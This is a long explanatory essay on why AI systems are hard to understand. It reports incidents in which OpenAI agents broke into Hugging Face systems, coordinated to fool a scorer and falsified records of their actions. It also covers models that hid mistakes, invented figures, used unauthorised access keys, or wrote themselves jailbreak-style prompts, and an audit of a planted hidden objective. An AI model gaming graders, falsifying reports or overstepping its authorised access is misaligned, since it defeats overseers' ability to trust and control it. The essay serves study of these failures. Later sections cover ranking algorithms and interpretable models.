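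The agents' motive took longer to establish. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack seemed mainly motivated by "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". In July The Decoder had given the more obvious explanation, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up their message board. They kept going because they had read a published description of the test and thought that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

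The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough, and their further work did not raise their scores.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes, with varying confidence. The strongest evidence concerns tasks that looked hopeless. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and the ones that drove the incident used a very large amount of reasoning.

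OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July. It believes the unauthorised messages came from other training, in which it had deliberately let agents work together. Neither explanation is supported by an experiment like Anthropic's on blackmail, in which researchers repeat part of the training and see what changes.

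The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications that worked. But the agents' actions fit their written reasoning. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports Cotra's observation that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to the system that would score them. An agent whose only goal was to find the answers would have had little reason to do that.

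### Six reports and a shelved model

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst of them, including the "motives" behind them and how training had produced those motives. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a step in this direction in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) notes that OpenAI intends to publish such reports whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" what happened.

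In most of the six cases it is easy to guess how the behaviour could have earned a better score. Of the guesses in the right-hand column, only the remark about the 27 summaries is OpenAI's.

| What happened | How it might have helped the score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, left notes telling itself to hide mistakes or invented facts from the user. | A grader who does not notice the mistake gives a higher mark. |
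| A model that could not find income figures for a Californian county tried an access key it had no permission to use, then made the figures up. | Invented figures may look better than no figures. |
| A model that had to cite a source for a list of lakes uploaded its own file to the internet and tried to cite that. | The answer then had a source. |
| Various models used an internal software store as a message board. | Shared information makes tasks easier. |
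| Agents with instructions to exchange only local files put them on a public website. | They could get on with the task. |
| In 27 summaries written for its own later use, an unreleased model told itself to ignore its normal constraints. | OpenAI sees no obvious advantage. |

The 27 summaries are the strangest case. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* quotes part of one: "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." The wording resembles the prompts people write to get chatbots to break their rules. Many such prompts are on the internet, so the model may have been imitating them. Imitation would explain the style, but not why a model would address such a text to itself during a long task.

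The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the uploaded citation to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026. If both dates are right, it went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* repeats the warning. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the 27 summaries were an isolated case or part of a wider problem.

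Less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before the public could use the model, but the result does not show whether training had rewarded the behaviour or the model had learned it in some other way.

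After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its training against this fault, and GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the evaluation the company built afterwards. The next version was nevertheless unreliable. The two sets of tests may have differed, but GPT-6 Astra's clean result evidently did not establish how its successor would behave.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

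### Searching for a planted goal

In all these cases someone noticed bad behaviour first and then looked for the cause. An auditor would like to find a bad goal before it does any harm. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes Anthropic's 2025 attempt to do this with a model whose goal the company already knew.

The researchers chose a goal that could plausibly arise by accident. During training, a separate program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and reward models have flaws. The researchers invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents describing the flaws, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the others, which it had only read about. So it had learned the general goal of doing whatever it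 believed reward models score highly, not just a list of tricks. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing its goal or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

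This is the best evidence that an audit can discover what goal a model has learned. It also supports the view that auditors need more than a chat window, though four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The task was also easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents that described the flaws, so a team that searched for the right words could find the goal almost fully stated. The training levels in CoinRun contained no written description of the goal the agent learned, which was to go right.

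Anthropic says in *Teaching Claude why* that its auditing methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take "catastrophic autonomous action".

### Is "goal" only a shorthand?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that talk of learned goals makes it sound more mysterious than it is. On this view, somebody rewarded the wrong thing or left something out of the training, and engineers found the mistake afterwards, as with any faulty product. The sceptic takes "goal" to be a convenient word for a pattern of behaviour, as when people say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees.

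The GPT-4o update fits this description well. OpenAI changed the reward, the model changed with it, and a plausible explanation was available within a week. Most of the six reports also seem to describe reward hacking. The blackmail case partly fits. Anthropic's explanation that the model was drawing on stories about evil AI is close to Salvaggio's view that it was continuing a story, and the missing safety training was an ordinary oversight. But engineers had to run experiments to choose between two explanations, and they still say only that one is "largely" responsible.

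The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the objective was not badly specified. The rest of the sceptic's account still fits, because the cause is clear and nobody needs to imagine a mind to understand it. One could count the lack of variety in the training levels as a fault of specification, but then a correct specification would have to cover every situation the system might meet.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain by a faulty score. Training had reinforced cheating, which explains why agents looked for shortcuts. It less easily explains why they worked for days on something that could not raise their scores, or why some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the others. To predict what they would do next, an observer needed to know what they were trying to achieve and what they mistakenly believed about the scorer; the actual scoring program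 would have been little help. The 27 summaries fit the sceptic's account worst, because they have no obvious reward and no agreed cause.

Whether "goal" is a shorthand matters less than whether it predicts anything. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let τ be the path that a system takes in a new situation. They compare two probabilities:

*p*_agent(τ) and *p*_device(τ)

*p*_agent is the chance of seeing that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have. *p*_device is the chance of seeing it if the system is following a fixed rule for moving, averaged over possible rules. When the system earns little reward in the new situation, a larger *p*_agent means it has learned the wrong goal, and a larger *p*_device means it is failing without pursuing a goal. The researchers tested this on a small grid where a program had to reach a particular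 square. When they moved the target, one program went efficiently to the old location, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another program got stuck when it had to start from a new square, and its probability was 0.07.

But even a simple system may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose its moves and one that estimated how many points lay ahead. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials, so the part that chose its moves was just going right, not aiming for the wall that the other part treated as valuable.

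OpenAI's agents were even less consistent. Copies of the same model reached opposite decisions about the attack. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, with no change to their parameters. Developers may therefore have to examine what goal such a model has learned separately for each set of instructions and each kind of agent it works with.

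Nobody can yet run the calculation on a language model. It requires listing the goals the model might have and giving each a starting probability, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

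## What recommendation, advertising and scoring systems show

Nobody knows for certain what goals a language model has learned, but systems that rank posts or score patients usually have an objective that can be written in one line. Their developers choose something to predict, such as comments or medical bills, and can later compare the predictions with what happened. People have also used these systems for longer than language models, so there is more evidence of their effects. Some companies knew their system's formula but did not know how it affected people, and one measured an effect but could not find its cause.

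### Twitter's political experiment

When Twitter (now X) began using machine learning to rank its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Its researchers later used this control group to find out which politicians gained from the ranking. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Hardt and colleagues compared the group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

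Let *r* be the share of a group that saw at least one tweet from a party. Then

amplification = *r*(ranked) / *r*(newest first) − 1

If 10 per cent of users with the old timeline saw a party's tweets and 20 per cent of users with the ranked one did, the amplification is 100 per cent.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but by different amounts. In Canada it added 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The main party of the right gained significantly more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries, and in Germany there was no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones in the same country, contrary to what many people had supposed.

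When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, they found no significant link between a politician's party and amplification. The result for whole parties therefore does not necessarily mean that the ranking model gave higher scores to politicians of the right. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each timeline has 100 users. Every politician reaches 10 users on the old timeline and 20 on the ranked one, so ranking amplifies each of the four by 100 per cent.

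| | People reached, newest first | People reached, ranked | Amplification of the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A: separate audiences at first, the same audience after ranking | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Party B: the same audience at first, separate audiences after ranking | 10 | 40 | 300% |

So the gap between parties may have come from which users saw the tweets, without any right-wing politician scoring higher than a comparable left-wing one.

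Twitter admitted that it did not know the cause. The company wrote that the study identified what was happening, but that why it happened was "a significantly more difficult question" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. It said it would need further analysis to decide what, if anything, to change. Huszár and colleagues mention that parties may use Twitter in different ways, but do not pursue the point.

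Nobody knew about this effect until Twitter measured it, and people who had the code, the models and the logs still did not know what caused it. The experiment had flaws, though they do not obviously explain the result. Users in the control group still saw posts that others had found through the ranking and shared, which probably made the measured effect too small. Twitter had also been using the differences between the groups to adjust its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment.

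### Facebook's points

Facebook announced a large change to its News Feed in January 2018. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people", and would do this by predicting which posts each user might want to interact with. Facebook (2021) later explained that its ranking models include neural networks trained on several prediction tasks at once.

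Engineers still had to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Leaving out a few kinds of interaction, the formula was

points = *k* × (likes + 5 × reactions + 5 × plain reshares + 30 × significant comments)

A reaction was one of the emoji for love, laughter, surprise, sadness or anger. A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. The factor *k* stood for how close the people were, and was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

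Here is how two invented posts would compare if *k* were 1 for both:

| | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 60 | 4 "love" | 2 | 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 |
| Article about immigration | 10 | 16 "angry" | 8 | 10 + 80 + 240 = 330 |

The article drew about half as many interactions as the photograph but scored more than twice as many points. The closeness factor could reverse that order. If everyone arguing about the article were a stranger, it would score 99 points and rank below the photograph, but in a group it would score 165 and still rank above it.

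*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, focused on the angry reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions carried the same weight, and the arithmetic partly supports this objection. If angry reactions earned no points, the invented article would still have 250, because most of its score came from comments. Angry reactions were also rare. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, anger would supply less than 2 per cent of the points from those three buttons. Its weight could matter a great deal only to the posts that attracted most of the angry reactions.

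Those were the posts that Facebook least wanted to spread. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. Publishers and politicians had meanwhile noticed which posts did well. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the team running one Polish party's accounts estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. In a Facebook survey in the summer of 2018, many users thought their feeds had got worse.

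Facebook wrote the formula but did not know how people would respond to it. The company had surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries, in a little over a month, to help set the weights, and a spokeswoman told Metz that it had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. Such tests can measure how users respond to a new ranking of existing posts, but not how publishers will respond, because a publisher has little reason to write angrier headlines until the change reaches everybody rather than, say, 1 per cent of its readers. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Wall Street Journal that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

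It also did not fully understand the problem it was trying to solve. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and a data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline and "never really figured out why".

Facebook later knew more but was slow to act. An employee had suspected early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. It was already doing this for political and health content, where early tests had shown less false material. By Stepanov's account, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to a test but would not launch the change more widely if it greatly reduced meaningful interactions.

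The weight of the angry reaction fell from five to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September of that year. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company could have gained these benefits years earlier by cutting this one weight, without reducing activity, but nobody there knew that because nobody had tried it.

The documents also show a flaw in Facebook's scoring. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could halve its score, which was enough to demote an average post with a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion points, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

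### Five months without a cause

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as misleading were getting up to 30 per cent more views, when the system should have demoted them. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but came back several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) is based on an internal report, which called the problem a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to possible risks. The system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

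Meta, Facebook's parent company, traced the failure to a software bug. According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years. Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said the inconsistencies had appeared five times and caused small, temporary increases in Meta's internal measures. According to TechHQ, he also said the report had "vastly overstated" the bug. The 30 per cent figure does not necessarily conflict with Osborne's account, because it applies to one set of accounts, and a large rise there could be a small one across the whole feed.

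Facebook knew about the effect only because its staff were measuring the spread of misinformation, and for those five months it did not know the cause. The public found out because somebody leaked the report. Any software can have a bug that stays dormant for two years, but when a feed uses more than 10,000 signals and its users change their behaviour with the news, engineers must first rule out many explanations other than a bug. Facebook once had an internal tool that helped staff understand why a particular post ranked where it did. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a document in which an employee mourns the tool's loss.

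### Ink in a lake

Developers of language models can at least name the data sources they collected, but Facebook's advertising engineers were not sure they could say where their data went. In 2021, privacy engineers on the team that builds the company's advertising systems wrote in an internal document, later obtained by Motherboard, that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. They wrote that it therefore could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose.

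They compared the company's data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink is a mixture of what users told Facebook, what other companies supplied, and sensitive details such as religion. Once it spreads, nobody can put it back in the bottle or keep it in one part of the lake.

The unknown here was what data went into the system. If engineers cannot trace whether a user's religion reached the system that picks advertisements, they cannot tell whether it influenced the choice, however well they understand the model. In a case that was already known, people had given Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the company had passed the numbers to advertisers and to the feature that suggests friends, which users had not expected. Gizmodo and a group of academics discovered this from outside the company.

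Facebook denied that the document showed any breach of privacy law. A spokesperson said that it left out the company's extensive processes and controls, and that it described technical solutions Facebook was building to meet new rules. Two employees whom Facebook made available to Motherboard nevertheless said that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data, though it did have some controls, such as a marker that travels with the data of users who have opted out of its use in advertising. The document's writers had a reason to describe the problem starkly, because they were arguing for spending money on it, but they were also the people best placed to know about it.

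### A health score that predicted bills

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose which patients with complicated illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, including the tool's inputs, its scores and what happened to the patients afterwards.

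The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than White patients with the same score, even though race was not an input to the scoring system.

This happened because the developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care but trained the algorithm to predict how much patients would cost. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor and less trust in the health system.

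Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of spending for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five will each cost $10,000, so an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly must give them the same score. The real algorithm also gave similar scores to Black and White patients with similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong.

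To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the least ill White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation relied on how ill people turned out to be, which is information no algorithm has in advance. The researchers therefore also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. When they trained one to predict total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent for one trained in the same way to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide than the simulation's to what a hospital could gain by changing the target. Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments,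 but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

The developer knew that the algorithm's target was cost, and it did what it was trained to do. But the hospitals using the algorithm could not see its effect on Black patients from the score. Researchers found this effect without explaining any of the algorithm's parameters. They needed the scores, the medical records and the knowledge that the target was cost, and outsiders can rarely get all three for a commercial product.

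### Race in an X-ray

A model can still have information about race when race is left out of its inputs. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. These were research models that no hospital was using.

The researchers measured success by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient of a given race than to a random patient of another. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their models reached between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, even on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

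Then they tried to find out how. They took each explanation they could think of and tested whether it was enough:

| Possible cue | What they found |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | It predicted race hardly better than chance (0.55). |
| Diagnosed diseases | They gave 0.61 at best. |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | They gave 0.65 at best. |
| Dense bone, which shows up bright | With the information about bone density removed, the score for Black patients was still about 0.95. |
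| One part of the picture | No single part was necessary, and one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as all of it. |

Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the X-rays until only the finest detail remained and a person could no longer make out any anatomy. The models still performed well. The researchers concluded that a mixture of features might be partly responsible, but could not identify a specific one that explained the result.

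In this case the specialists were surprised by the ability and could not explain it, although they had built the models themselves and had no reason to withhold information from each other. The experiment does not show whether a commercial model that looks for pneumonia uses the same information. Training a network to predict race leads it to use whatever information reveals race, which a network trained for another task may not need.

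Researchers can sometimes identify the cue a model uses. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, but they were less accurate on race and did not carry over well to other institutions. Their limited success with race seemed to come from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. The X-ray result may one day have an equally ordinary explanation.

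### What outsiders have found

Outsiders could not create a control group like Twitter's, but they have studied its ranking with volunteers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, from 2023, found that the effect depended on the user's politics. For 51 participants on the far left, the ranking made the far-left accounts they followed 21.8 per cent more visible. It seemed to make right-leaning accounts 11.2 per cent less visible, though the margin of error includes no effect. This need not contradict the finding of Huszár and colleagues, since an average over a country can hide opposite effects on different users. The sample was also small, and Twitter had had three years to change its ranking.

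The 2025 audit *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with the newest ones. The selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets usually vary) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also judged the selected tweets more partisan and had a worse opinion of the other side after reading them. Huszár and colleagues had found no advantage for extreme parties, but they classified tweets by the politician who wrote them, and a politician from a moderate party can write a very partisan tweet.

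Both audits examine effects, and outsiders who want to understand the mechanisms depend on what a company publishes. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* (2023) offers "system cards" that describe how its AI systems rank content. Twitter went further in March 2023 and published much of its ranking code, but not the trained models' parameters or the data used to train them. Readers can see from the code which interactions the company rewards. That kind of information would have been enough to reveal that Facebook gave a comment 30 points, but not to explain why Canada's Conservatives gained more than its Liberals.

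The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems, and to pay for an independent audit. Such an audit can force a company to look for harmful effects, but the auditors can find the causes of those effects only if the company is able to find them.

### Were these ordinary management failures?

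Much of this could have happened without machine learning. In *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, Carpenter (2022) draws a lesson about management from the ranking failure. Hagey and Horwitz likewise conclude from the internal documents that Facebook knew a lot about its platform's flaws but often lacked the will or the ability to deal with them.

This is right for several of the cases. Tracking where data goes is record-keeping, and a company could lose track of its payroll in the same way. A score without an upper limit is a design mistake that a careful colleague might have caught. Managers who had the evidence chose to delay action on the angry reaction. The health score's developer used costs because the whole industry did, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. A clerk ranking patients by expected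 bills by hand would have produced the same bias, and someone who asked whether bills measure need could have foreseen it.

The rest would have been harder to prevent, even with better management. Facebook could have tested its 2018 formula on a small share of users for a year and still not learned how publishers and political parties would respond, because they had no reason to respond until the formula applied to everyone. It could have introduced the change one country at a time and watched what publishers did. That would have revealed the harm sooner, when it affected fewer people, but only after it had begun.

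The X-ray models are the clearest exception to the objection, because no manager was hiding anything or protecting revenue, and the researchers tested one explanation after another. Twitter's case is less clear. The company did much of what a critic could ask, keeping a control group for years, looking for a political effect and publishing an awkward result. But it made its statement when it had only begun to look for a cause, so the statement proves only that the cause was not obvious to people with full access. To find the cause, Twitter would probably have had to change one part of the ranking at a time and remeasure each party's reach in seven countries, while politicians kept adapting to whatever the ranking rewarded.

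## How much of the opacity is chosen

Twitter used to show every user the newest posts first, a rule that anyone could follow. Its engineers replaced that rule with a model that nobody could fully explain. If they had kept the old rule, they would have had no political effect to explain. Some critics therefore think much of the opacity of AI is chosen, because organisations use a complex model where a simple one would work, or keep a simple one secret.

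### The case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes about decisions that can do serious harm, such as granting parole. She argues that, at least for structured data, many developers are wrong to assume that a readable model would be less accurate. Structured data means tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of arrests. On such data, she says, simple methods usually do about as well as neural networks once someone has prepared the columns carefully.

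Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

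Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that a person can read. She presents this as a theory and admits that such a model may be hard to find.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. The second model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If the two agree on 90 per cent of decisions, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that theirs is wrong.

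### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It takes in the answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, and produces a score from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. The company that owns it, Equivant, keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

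1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS chose it from a vast number of possible lists by minimising

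(share of cases predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. A list of three rules that was wrong 35 per cent of the time would have a total penalty of 0.38, so it would be chosen over a list of ten rules that was wrong 33 per cent of the time and had a penalty of 0.43. Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, reports that the three rules and COMPAS make each kind of mistake at similar rates.

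In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found that a formula with only two inputs, a person's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that these people were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

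COMPAS is right 65 per cent of the time, which is not hard to match. These results therefore show that it gains little from its many questions, but a simple rule might still do worse than the best possible predictor. However, Rudin cites other studies in which more complex machine learning also did no better at predicting reoffending.

The long form and the secrecy cause problems of their own. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Journalists at ProPublica, who could not see the formula, built their own to imitate it. Theirs used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these records, so a formula that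 uses race can imitate one that does not.

COMPAS may not be complicated. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. She sees no obvious way for a company to profit from three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions the law could forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs as well, or at least require organisations to report how well readable models perform.

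Readable models are sometimes less accurate, as in the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, where the neural networks were right more often than the readable rules. Rudin might blame the method used to find the rules, since she says older methods, which add conditions one at a time, tend to produce poor rules. But she also says readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that many organisations have nobody who can build them.

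### Why the argument has not carried over to language

A lender can interpret an income of 40,000 by itself, but the meaning of a word like "bank" depends on the words around it. Rudin sees a similar difficulty with images, where a model that relied on a few pixels would make no sense. Her group instead took an image network and added a final layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of the training images. The network identifies a sparrow, for instance, by how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of other sparrows. The modified network was about as accurate as the original, but its earlier layers, which produce the patterns being compared, are still an ordinary neural network.

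A language model also has to contain far more than a risk score does. It has to include the capital of Texas, rhymes for "grab it" and a way to add numbers, and each of these lowers its average error only slightly. A rule for adding three-digit numbers might help with one word in a million, so CORELS would never keep it with λ at 0.01. If λ were small enough to keep such rules, the list would be far too long to read.

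The theory about Rashomon sets does not solve this problem. There must be a great many good language models, but nobody has found a readable one that competes with the rest. Rudin's proposed law would therefore not restrict chatbots. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says that the field developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. It criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

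### Networks with most of the connections removed

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to build a readable language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting connections pushes the model to keep each concept in one place.

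The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that could make it accurately with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

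The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

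A second circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To detect whether it is inside a list within a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model closes only one. As predicted, long lists caused this mistake. They also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets by a similar method.

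Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for the simple chatbot that costs about $100 to train, a sparse version would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 to train. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

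Even in these small models, the researchers explained only three circuits in detail, which they chose for their apparent simplicity. Explaining each took about a day's work, and one was only partly readable. They also write that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. The researchers trained a sparse model to imitate an ordinary model layer by layer, along with a way to convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect.

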